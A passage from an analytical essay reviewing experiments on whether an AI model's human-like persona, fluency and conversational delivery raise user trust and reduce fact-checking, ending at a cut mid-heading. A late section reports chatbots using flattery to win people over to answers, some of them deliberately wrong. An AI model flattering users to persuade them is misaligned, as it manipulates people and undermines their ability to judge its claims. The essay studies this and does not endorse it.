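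The evidence that "I" works better than impersonal wording is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement. Within each group, people agreed less often with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, but the drop was 6 percentage points with "I" and 14 with impersonal wording, which favors impersonal wording. The clearest difference was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again.

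The experiment also had no group in which the AI said "I" and sounded sure, the combination that worries critics most. The trivia game by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and there a confident "I" seemed to have little more effect than a plain statement.

It is less certain whether hedges led people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But the three groups that saw AI answers did not differ significantly in their use of sources. People's reports were also unreliable. Participants said they had based their answer on reading the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of questions, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. People may therefore count a glance at a title as validation,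 which is a reason to be cautious about the intentions Cohn and colleagues recorded.

### A chatbot called Alex

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) changed much more about the chatbot than a pronoun. Across two studies, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food.

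The first study asked 1,100 people what made the chatbot seem human or not. Participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether it understood their perspective (24.4%) and its response speed (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. But 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire offered that option, so anthropomorphism scores may partly reflect ideas that the questions suggest.

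The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six of the countries to different versions of the chatbot. One set of changes gave it a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and varied response times. Another set made it warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a style that matched the user's. The version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither. The increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

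Making the chatbot more human-like did not increase trust overall. Participants played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the usual version of this game, the experimenter multiplies the points the player hands over, and the partner decides how many to give back. Participants gave almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.12).

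This game measures whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, not whether they believe what it says. Someone might give the chatbot 80 points and still look up what it says about cholesterol. The game had no claims to verify or sources to open, and the chats beforehand were mostly small talk. The ratings of competence and intelligence are more relevant to premise 1, because people have more reason to believe a speaker who seems to know the subject. The human-like design did not significantly change either rating.

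An overall average can also hide opposite effects. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust. In Japan, trust fell with the version that had a name and varied response times but no extra warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effect of human-like design depends on culture. That may be true, but these comparisons had only about 100 people per version in each country. There were also 108 comparisons (three for each of six outcomes in six countries), and chance alone would make about five of them significant.

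This experiment gives more support to Robert's point about business. People sent more messages to the human-like chatbot (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations), although they didn't trust it more. In the first study, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI system even more human-like than the one they had just used. A company could therefore gain from human-like design even if it didn't change trust. Longer conversations also expose users to more claims, so users could accept more false ones even if they check the same share as before.

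### A human-like voice

A voice might have more influence than a name, since speech also carries tone and hesitation. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared two voices for an AI symptom checker. They asked 81 people to read short descriptions of patients and choose one of three diagnoses. A recorded voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and participants chose again. Each person heard a human-like voice, with breaths and the German equivalent of "um", for four cases and a flat, machine-like voice for the other four.

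Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers detected no difference between the two voices in how often participants did this. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy than the other, but about equally competent.

The experiment does not rule out a difference between the voices' effects. For each voice, the researchers measured how much the odds of people changing their diagnosis rose when the AI contradicted them rather than agreed. They estimated that this odds ratio was 3.66 times as large with the human-like voice, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 38.99. The interval is wide mainly because people changed their minds only four times in 324 trials when the AI agreed with them.

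For overreliance, the contradicted trials matter more. The researchers' model implies that people changed their diagnosis in about 45% of these with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one. Each voice had only 162 such trials, so a true difference of 10 points is hard to rule out.

The sample was also unusual. Sixteen participants came from a live event and the rest from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85% were under 35. Participants found even the human-like voice fairly artificial, so a more convincing one might have had a larger effect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues (2024) in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices between identical options.

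Nobody scored the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the 45.7% figure doesn't show how much of the switching was overreliance. Someone who knows little about medicine may be sensible to reconsider when a symptom checker disagrees. But after a contradiction, participants took an average of only 6 seconds to make their final choice, which left little time to consult another source.

### Companions and machines

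People also learn to see AI as human-like from how others describe it. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects to headlines about AI models lying, cheating or plotting murder because they suggest that the programs have intentions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of different descriptions, using videos under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A control group watched no video.

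In the first study, 470 people rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. On a 7-point scale, people who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the others. The difference appeared again nine months later in a second study of 604 people. This supports EPIC's concern that descriptions shape what people believe about AI.

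Those beliefs did not lead participants to agree with the model more often. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave Theta's answer 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% after no video. In the first study, people who watched the companion video also reported less trust in language models' output than those who watched the tool video.

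The machine video made people's agreement depend more on whether Theta's answers were consistent. Half of the answers contradicted themselves. One said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had completely banned diving there. The odds of agreeing were about 2.9 times as high for consistent answers as for self-contradictory ones without a video, and about 5.2 times as high after the machine video. Average agreement barely changed, as with the invented persona in the second section that prompts scrutiny.

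This does not show that a machine-like persona has the same effect. Theta's style was the same for everyone, and the video explained how language models produce text, which may have taught people to expect errors. People who watched it also felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing, so dislike of AI does not explain why they were more careful. Noticing a contradiction within an answer is also scrutiny rather than checking.

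### Why human-likeness and trust go together

Critics can point to many studies in which people who find a system more human-like also trust it more. Cohn and colleagues found this too, but one of the five items in their human-likeness score was competence, which is itself a reason for trust. In Reani and colleagues' experiment on a financial chatbot, people who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more. Finding it more human-like was associated with seeing less risk in following its advice among people who knew little about finance, but more risk among those who knew more.

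Participants in these studies formed their own impressions of human-likeness, which were not randomly assigned. People who enjoy using chatbots may rate them highly on everything. Trust might also come first, and a chatbot may seem more human to someone who has found its answers helpful. In either case, removing human-like features would not necessarily reduce trust.

The experiments may also have changed impressions too little to affect trust. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the most human-like version raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.3 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of human-likeness added 0.3 standard deviations of trust, the design would raise trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of their trust game. Their result is good evidence that giving a text chatbot a name, emojis and small talk has little effect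 on this kind of trust. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that seems far more human, such as one with a lifelike voice that someone talks to every day.

### Taking the "I" away

Some critics want assistants to sound clearly artificial. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, Milford and colleagues (2025) argue for this on the grounds that human-like medical AI exploits features that inspire trust, imports biases about who looks trustworthy and may compete with patients' relationships with their doctors. Xiao and colleagues reply to critics more generally that human-like cues make systems easier to use, and that designers should adjust those cues to match what a system can do.

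Neither side can cite an experiment in which removing "I" made users check more. The strongest remaining reasons for removing it, such as Shneiderman's concern about responsibility, don't depend on checking. Researchers could easily test his claim by showing people the two refusals and asking who had decided not to help. One possible drawback of removing "I" is that an assistant would have to write "It's not clear" instead of "I'm not sure", and some users may take that to mean that nobody knows.

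## Fluent prose and conversational delivery

An assistant with no name and no "I" would still write clear sentences and answer the exact question the user typed. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects belief. Research on the conversational delivery of chatbots is only a few years old and points to a different cause.

### What processing fluency is

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to take in. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that simpler words, larger type and stronger contrast all increase it. It also depends on the reader, since "serum cholesterol" slows down most people but not a cardiologist.

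Polished grammar makes prose easier to read, but a grammatically perfect contract can still be almost unreadable. Confidence is separate from fluency, because "filtered coffee raises cholesterol less" and "filtered coffee may raise cholesterol less" are about equally easy to read. Warmth can make an answer easier or harder to read. A greeting puts extra words before the answer, but the warm style in the flood-defence experiment made the answers easier to read. Changing an assistant's tone will probably change its fluency too.

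### Why easy statements seem true

People seldom know why a sentence felt easy to read. It may be short, or in a clear typeface, or it may match something they already know. True statements are often easier to read, partly because people see them more often. There is one correct date for the sinking of the *Titanic* and many wrong ones, so the correct date is the one most readers have seen before. Ease is therefore a reasonable clue to truth, but people also rely on it when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the typeface.

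Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) found that repeating a statement makes people rate it as more likely to be true. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated 60 plausible statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered subjects such as sport and politics, and few students would have known whether they were true. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed level. The rise occurred for both true and false statements. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect.

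Repetition also makes a statement familiar, and people might trust a familiar statement because they assume they read it somewhere reliable. Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by changing only the colour of the text, which made statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones slightly more often.

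A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.5 standard deviations. Ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.4 from one reading to the next. These effects are similar to the average for credible human sources, but in practice they often move people only from "no idea" to "maybe". That shift could still stop someone from checking if they were already close to the level of confidence they wanted. Repetition is also common in chats because assistants restate their claims in summaries, in follow-up answers, and sometimes when a user asks "Are you sure?"

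Training can reverse people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to read. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were mostly false, and afterwards they tended to judge easy-to-read statements false. Users could in principle learn that an assistant's smooth prose isn't evidence that its answers are right, but they would need to find out which answers were wrong.

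### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it seem truer even to people who could correctly name the kilt when asked. Psychologists had long assumed that this truth effect applied only when people didn't know the answer. The ratings often rose from a low starting point, so people did not necessarily come to believe the statement.

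Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that when participants judged the accuracy of each statement the first time they saw it, repetition no longer made falsehoods that contradicted what they knew seem truer later. This didn't help with claims they knew nothing about. An assistant's users who habitually ask "is this right?" while reading might therefore catch an error about a familiar subject like kilts, but probably not one about an unfamiliar subject like caffeine limits.

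### Hard-to-read text does not make people think harder

If easy text makes people less careful, difficult text might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported evidence for this from 40 Princeton students, who solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One puzzle asked for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first.) Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint grey font.

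The finding did not replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that the difficult font slowed people slightly but did not affect how many puzzles they solved. They looked for groups or settings in which the font helped and found none. Thompson and colleagues (2013) had also found no improvement in accuracy across five experiments.

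These failures concern fonts and reasoning puzzles, so they aren't evidence against the truth effect, but they do undermine the inference that ease makes a statement seem truer by making people reason less. Ease can make a statement seem truer while people reason as much as before. If that is what happens, making text harder to read only makes it less believable, whether or not it is true. The truth effect therefore supports premise 1 (that manner changes how credible something seems) much more than premise 2 (that the impression replaces scrutiny).

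Thompson and colleagues did link one kind of ease to less thinking. When an answer came to mind quickly, people felt surer of it and spent less time reconsidering it. An assistant also answers within seconds, but nobody in those experiments was using one, and an answer someone reads may not feel like one they thought of themselves.

### Eloquent and wrong, or curt and right

*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), an experiment by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested fluent and curt wording, each with both accurate and false answers. Users rated a fluent chatbot that gave false answers as highly as a curt one that gave accurate answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

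The comparison changes both the wording and the accuracy, so at least three explanations fit the result. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer | Fluency adds credibility | Fluency hides errors | Users notice neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and accurate | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Fluent and false | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and accurate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and false | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The fluent false answer ties with the curt accurate one in every column. Premise 2 requires that fluency stop people from noticing mistakes, and this happens only in the middle column. In the last column, wording has no effect, and users can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

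"Fluent" is also ambiguous here, because it can mean eloquent or easy to process. A curt answer such as "400 mg" takes less effort to read than an eloquent paragraph about caffeine, so it may have higher processing fluency. Eloquence might raise ratings because people value a fuller explanation, or because they think the writer put in more effort.

### The same answer from a chatbot and an encyclopedia

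In two experiments in 2023, Anderl and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate the credibility of the same short answers to general-knowledge questions, presented in different formats. Some people read the answers as a static encyclopedia entry. Others watched a screen recording of a chatbot typing them out, or heard a voice assistant speak them. Half of the answers were accurate, and the rest contained between two and four errors each. Some errors were contradictions that a careful reader could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

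Anderl and colleagues found that, in both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. For the text chatbot, the difference from the encyclopedia was significant only in the second experiment (p = .029, versus .212 in the first). They write in the abstract that people were better at detecting inaccuracies in static text than in answers from either kind of agent, which is a little stronger than the results for text chatbots justify. Brand names made no difference; in the second experiment, an unnamed chatbot had the same effect as ChatGPT.

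Fluency can't explain this pattern. After the last answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy the information was to understand and how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. They also rated their mental effort from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | Voice assistant | Text chatbot | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease, experiment 1 | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
| Ease, experiment 2 | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
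| Intelligent being, experiment 1 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Intelligent being, experiment 2 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Mental effort, experiment 1 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Mental effort, experiment 2 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.8 |

The encyclopedia was as easy to understand as the chatbot. The voice assistant was the hardest to understand, yet people found its information more credible than the encyclopedia's. Within each experiment, people who found the text easier rated it as more credible, as the truth effect predicts, but this would have made the encyclopedia more credible than the voice assistant, not less.

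Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is a better candidate. It was about a point higher with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia. Anderl and colleagues warn that they did not vary social presence independently, so it may accompany the effect without causing it. Another possible explanation is that a recording reveals text at its own pace, whereas having the whole entry on the screen from the start may make it easier to compare one sentence with another.

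When asked in general, participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but they then judged the agents' answers more credible than the encyclopedia's. A company that only asked users whether they trusted its chatbot would have underestimated how much they believed its answers.

### Health myths in three formats

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment from Poland that used still images, so the pacing problem doesn't arise. The 405 participants saw two true and two false health claims, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication.

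| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

Averaged over true and false claims, people did not rate the chatbot significantly more credible than the article. But they were only about half as good at telling true claims from false ones when the claims came from the chatbot. Fluency alone should raise belief in both kinds of claim, as repetition did for Hasher and colleagues. The smaller difference in belief between true and false claims looks more like the effect of a persona that replaces scrutiny, as described in the second section.

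The forum had the smallest gap, so the effect doesn't depend on the text coming from a machine. People may be less skeptical when a text takes the form of one party answering another. Or articles may make them more skeptical, because a claim about urine therapy looks stranger under a headline. The formats also differed in other ways, since the article had a photograph and the forum username suggested that the writer knew about health. There were only two claims of each kind, so the result could also depend on these particular myths. People still rated the false claims below the midpoint of the scale in every format, so on average they doubted them.

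Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no link between how often people used language models and how credible they found the ChatGPT version. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have made people more careful, at least when they had no indication of which claims were false.

Conversation doesn't always have this effect. Anderl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants found the same information about equally credible in the style of ChatGPT, Wikipedia and a plain text interface, though ChatGPT's conversational side was less prominent there. Participants also found text written by a language model clearer and more engaging than text written by people, but no more trustworthy, which is further evidence that readable prose alone doesn't increase trust.

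### A chatbot with a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was and whether users could check it. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The chatbot gave either few or many of what Liao and Sundar call conversationality cues. In a university article, McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the more conversational version as more "personable", and quotes Sundar as saying that chatbots seem convincing because their answers are so specific to the user's question. The contrast may therefore include some warmth and some tailoring. Each version came in four forms:

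- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that users had to click before continuing
- the same kind of button, but optional

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style weakening the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. (The second section covers its favourable counterpart, the machine heuristic.) In an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, they explained the effect by social presence instead. Both explanations could be true, but the change is a reason to be more confident in the effect than in its cause.

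The warning icon did not reduce trust. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and that nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. People who choose to click may already be more suspicious, so the results from the optional button alone can't show that checking lowered their trust. The results from the compulsory button are better evidence because trusting people had to click too.

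In this experiment, clicking the button let users find out whether evidence supported the answer, using a verification website that the researchers had built. That is a stronger check than asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" but a weaker one than searching independently, because users have to trust whoever supplies the tool. The share who clicked is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because these people thought they were testing a product, had asked only one question and had a button in front of them. In the coffee experiment, where the links were just listed under each reply, two-thirds of people never opened one.

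Every answer in this experiment was false, so it provides limited evidence about judgement. A conversational style might have raised belief in true advice by just as much, and a verification button might have made people suspicious of correct answers. The studies by Anderl and colleagues and by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used both true and false information, so they provide better evidence about whether people can still tell the two apart.

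### Less checking, or only more belief

These experiments had people rate credibility. Of the terms used so far, this is closest to agreement, but a rating commits people to less than a final answer does. Only two of the experiments recorded anything like checking.

Anderl and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had looked up any of the facts online. In the first experiment 44 of 600 said yes, and in the second 50 of 716 did (about 7% in each). The rate did not differ detectably between the encyclopedia, the chatbot and the voice assistant. But so few people checked that even the two experiments combined could easily have failed to detect a drop from 7% to 4%. Participants may also have under-reported their searches, since admitting to one might sound like confessing to cheating.

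The researchers then excluded everyone who said they had looked anything up, so the extra credibility of conversational answers can't have come from a drop in checking. It must have come from how the remaining participants judged the text in front of them. This supports premise 2 better than most of the evidence on warmth or the use of "I", because some of the errors were visible to anyone who read closely. However, participants reported about the same mental effort in every format. They may have been trying just as hard and noticing less, or they may be poor judges of their own effort.

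One could test premise 3 directly by comparing how many people clicked Liao and Sundar's optional button after a more conversational answer and after a less conversational one. But if the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 60 people, enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 60% clicking in one group and 35% in the other. Whether or not the comparison found a difference, the result would be hard to interpret without several times as many people.

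Some evidence from outside AI suggests that social presence might reduce checking. *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017), cited by Anderl and colleagues, reports eight experiments in which people evaluated ambiguous claims and could have them fact-checked. They requested fewer fact-checks when they felt that other people were present, as on a social media site, and a prompt that made them more vigilant increased checking again. These other people were fellow readers, though, not the source of the claims. People may check less in a group because they expect somebody else to spot a mistake, which would not apply to a user alone with a chatbot.

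### Whether fluency belongs to persona

A good encyclopedia entry is easy to read but has little or no persona, so it is simplest to treat fluency as a property of the writing that a persona can raise or lower. Jargon lowers it for most readers. A chatty style may raise it, or may lower it by making the answer hard to find among the small talk.

Conversational delivery is closer to persona, but part of it belongs to the interface. Addressing the user directly is a matter of tone, while text that appears as if someone were typing is an animation that a company could add or remove without changing the model. Conversational delivery also includes answers that fit the user's exact question, but these are the main thing people want from an assistant, and an impersonal one would provide them too.

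This matters for premise 4, that changing the persona would help, because removing an assistant's persona would leave its fluency intact, along with any credibility the fluency brings. Making the prose harder to read would remove some of that credibility, but from true claims as well as false ones, and the failed font experiments give no reason to expect that it would make users think better. If an assistant's right and wrong answers read equally well, users can't use fluency to tell them apart.

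Changing the conversational delivery is more promising than changing the prose, because the encyclopedia in Anderl and colleagues' experiments was as readable as the chatbot and people judged it more accurately. The researchers suggest that companies make their products feel less human when people are searching for information. An assistant could answer factual questions with a static entry and keep conversation for everything else. On the present evidence, users might then notice more of the errors that are visible in the text, such as the advice about the wolf. They would still have to look up the caffeine limit, because an entry with the wrong limit would look no different from a correct one.

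## Reasons for not checking that have nothing to do with persona

Since 2024, Google has shown AI Overviews at the top of many search pages. These short AI-written summaries link to their sources and are close to static entries, since they have no name and contain no small talk. Hardly anyone opens the sources, although we would expect a fair number of readers to do so if persona were the main reason people leave AI answers unchecked.

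Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The researchers looked only at the next page each person opened and at most three cited links per summary, so they will have missed some visits to sources.

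Searches that produce an AI summary are more often questions than other searches are, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the summary's effect. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on 1,065 people in the US. For two weeks, a browser extension removed the summaries for one group and left them for another. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people visited 0.61 outside sites per search without it and 0.38 with it. The two groups were equally satisfied with their searches, and over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries attracted about 8% of all clicks.

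Most of that drop in visits probably doesn't reflect less checking, because without a summary people have to open a site to get an answer. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves without clicking because the results page told them what they needed. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to search rankings that increased clicks while reducing predicted good abandonment, so more clicks don't always mean a better search. The 1% figure is a better guide to checking because people who open a cited source usually have an answer already, though some of them just want more detail.

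Agarwal and Sen moved a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search. That group visited 0.36 outside sites per search, against 0.52 for ordinary Google searches, with or without a summary. This doesn't show that the conversational format reduced visits, because AI Mode answers every query, while summaries appeared for only about 42% of ordinary searches. Many people in the AI Mode group also dropped out or found ways around the extension.

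### How often people open an assistant's references

The figures for chatbots are also low. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates asked questions of mid-2025 versions of nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. Still, the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate, and they mostly did so without looking at the references.

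MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports a much lower figure from a leaked OpenAI file. ChatGPT displayed links to one popular page 610,775 times, and users clicked them 4,238 times, a rate of 0.69%. This rate is per link, and Ouyang and Narechania counted an average of 9.5 references per ChatGPT response. If users opened one link for every ten such responses, the rate per link would be about 1%.

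Low rates like these limit how much damage a persona can do by discouraging checks. Suppose users check 12 of every 100 false claims they read. A persona that halved checking would raise the number left unchecked from 88 to 94, and one that stopped it altogether would raise it to 100. Neither is a large change. (A persona could still do harm by making people readier to agree, whether or not they check.)

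Every assistant in these figures has a persona, which might be why people check 12 claims rather than 50. The AI Overviews are weak evidence against this. They have very little persona and people open their sources even less, but that may be because people use Google for questions that matter less to them.

### What a check costs

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of just accepting the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake, none of which is a feature of persona.

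The theory fits how people treat references. Students in the experiment by Ouyang and Narechania hovered over references more than they clicked on them, and hovering takes less effort. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants said they valued sources, but interviewees suggested having assistants quote the relevant passage so that verification would be less work.

Whether people check also seems to depend more on having an answer at all than on how the assistant words it. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had an AI's answer reported far fewer web searches, and hedging the answer reversed only a small part of that drop. Some of the drop is harmless, because people without an AI had to search to find an answer. But people who saw unhedged answers were less accurate than those with no AI.

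Even a user with a perfectly accurate view of the assistant would leave most claims unchecked if checking took ten minutes and the claim hardly mattered. Persona could still play a part, since an assistant's manner could affect how often users expect errors.

### Machines that couldn't talk

People relied too much on machines long before machines could hold a conversation. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself.

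In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These students missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments that were always correct contradicted them. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the correct instruments were available to everyone.

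Habit and divided attention probably explain more of the failure to check than persona does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people were worse at noticing an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that experts are affected too and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Someone who asks an assistant a question while writing a report is in much the same position as the people in the 1993 study, because the assistant is usually right and the user is busy with something else.

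Checking also varies with the task when the assistant stays the same. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced something like code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, although they gave more detailed instructions. Anthropic suggests that users may have checked less because the output looked finished. Or they may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague, which the chat logs wouldn't record.

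### When nobody reveals the right answer

People can't learn to distrust an assistant if they never find out it was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in the most detail. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth on the same scale would be smoother.

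On the first four questions, the chatbot built up a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Correct answers revealed? | Chatbot's record | Participant had been unsure | Participant had been sure, and right |
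|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Four right | 95% | 67% |
| Yes | Four wrong | 61% | 21% |
| No | Four right | 90% | 38% |
| No | Four wrong | 89% | 48% |

The "unsure" column comes from two experiments with 251 students in total, in which the chatbot's final answer was right about half the time. The last column comes from a third experiment, in which the final answer was always wrong, whatever the chatbot's record, so the "accurate" chatbot that persuaded 38% of people had been accurate only before that answer. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = .35), so it gives no reason to think people prefer an adviser with a bad record. People didn't react to the record unless they were shown the answers.

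Many participants followed the chatbot even when they doubted its accuracy. After seeing it get four questions wrong in a row, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of those who were unsure followed it anyway. In the second experiment, some people who never saw the answers judged that the accurate chatbot had made fewer errors than the inaccurate one, but they followed both equally often.

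Some people in the third experiment saw only the assistant's answer, as a one-line hint with no argument. Hints changed 17% of people's answers, compared with 42% for conversations. When participants saw the correct answers, they followed 25% of hints if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. People can evidently learn from past accuracy which hints to trust, without any conversation.

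In the fourth experiment, people followed advice from GPT-5 more often than advice from other participants (83% against 65%). Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot guessed correctly. Those with a human adviser were about equally likely to guess that it was a person or a machine, and their guess made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice.

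Better arguments are a more likely explanation. The chatbot's typical message was about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when arguing for the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. A good record raised agreement with the chatbot on the last question from 55% to 90%, but it barely helped the humans. Perhaps their poor explanations weakened the trust they had earned by being right.

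These results make the effect of persona look small. The same model with the same instructions changed the minds of 67% of confident people who had seen it be right, but only 21% of those who had seen it be wrong. The odds differ by a factor of nearly eight, whereas Yazan and colleagues estimated a factor of about two for warmth. The comparison favors feedback, since four exposed errors in a row are a much stronger treatment than an emoji.

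Because participants could not consult outside sources, these experiments measured agreement rather than checking. Outside a laboratory, agreement and checking are connected, because checking is one of the main ways people find out that an assistant was wrong. Users who never check get little feedback about an assistant's errors, so they have little reason to start checking.

### Flattery

One result from the same experiments favours the persona view. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics used in 3,563 conversations. Among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot, flattery was the social tactic most clearly linked to changing their minds. The odds that a participant would come to agree were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot's first message contained flattery, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation.

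The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though. A chatbot may flatter people who seem open to persuasion, and the researchers adjusted only for features they could label, such as whether the participant's first message disagreed. Acknowledging the participant's view ("I get why you'd think that"), another way of being personable, was associated with failed persuasion. So were appeals to authority, but both associations disappeared when the researchers analysed the tactics together.

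Flattery doesn't seem to be necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but it still won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. The comparison is loose because the experiments had different participants.

### What the assistant says

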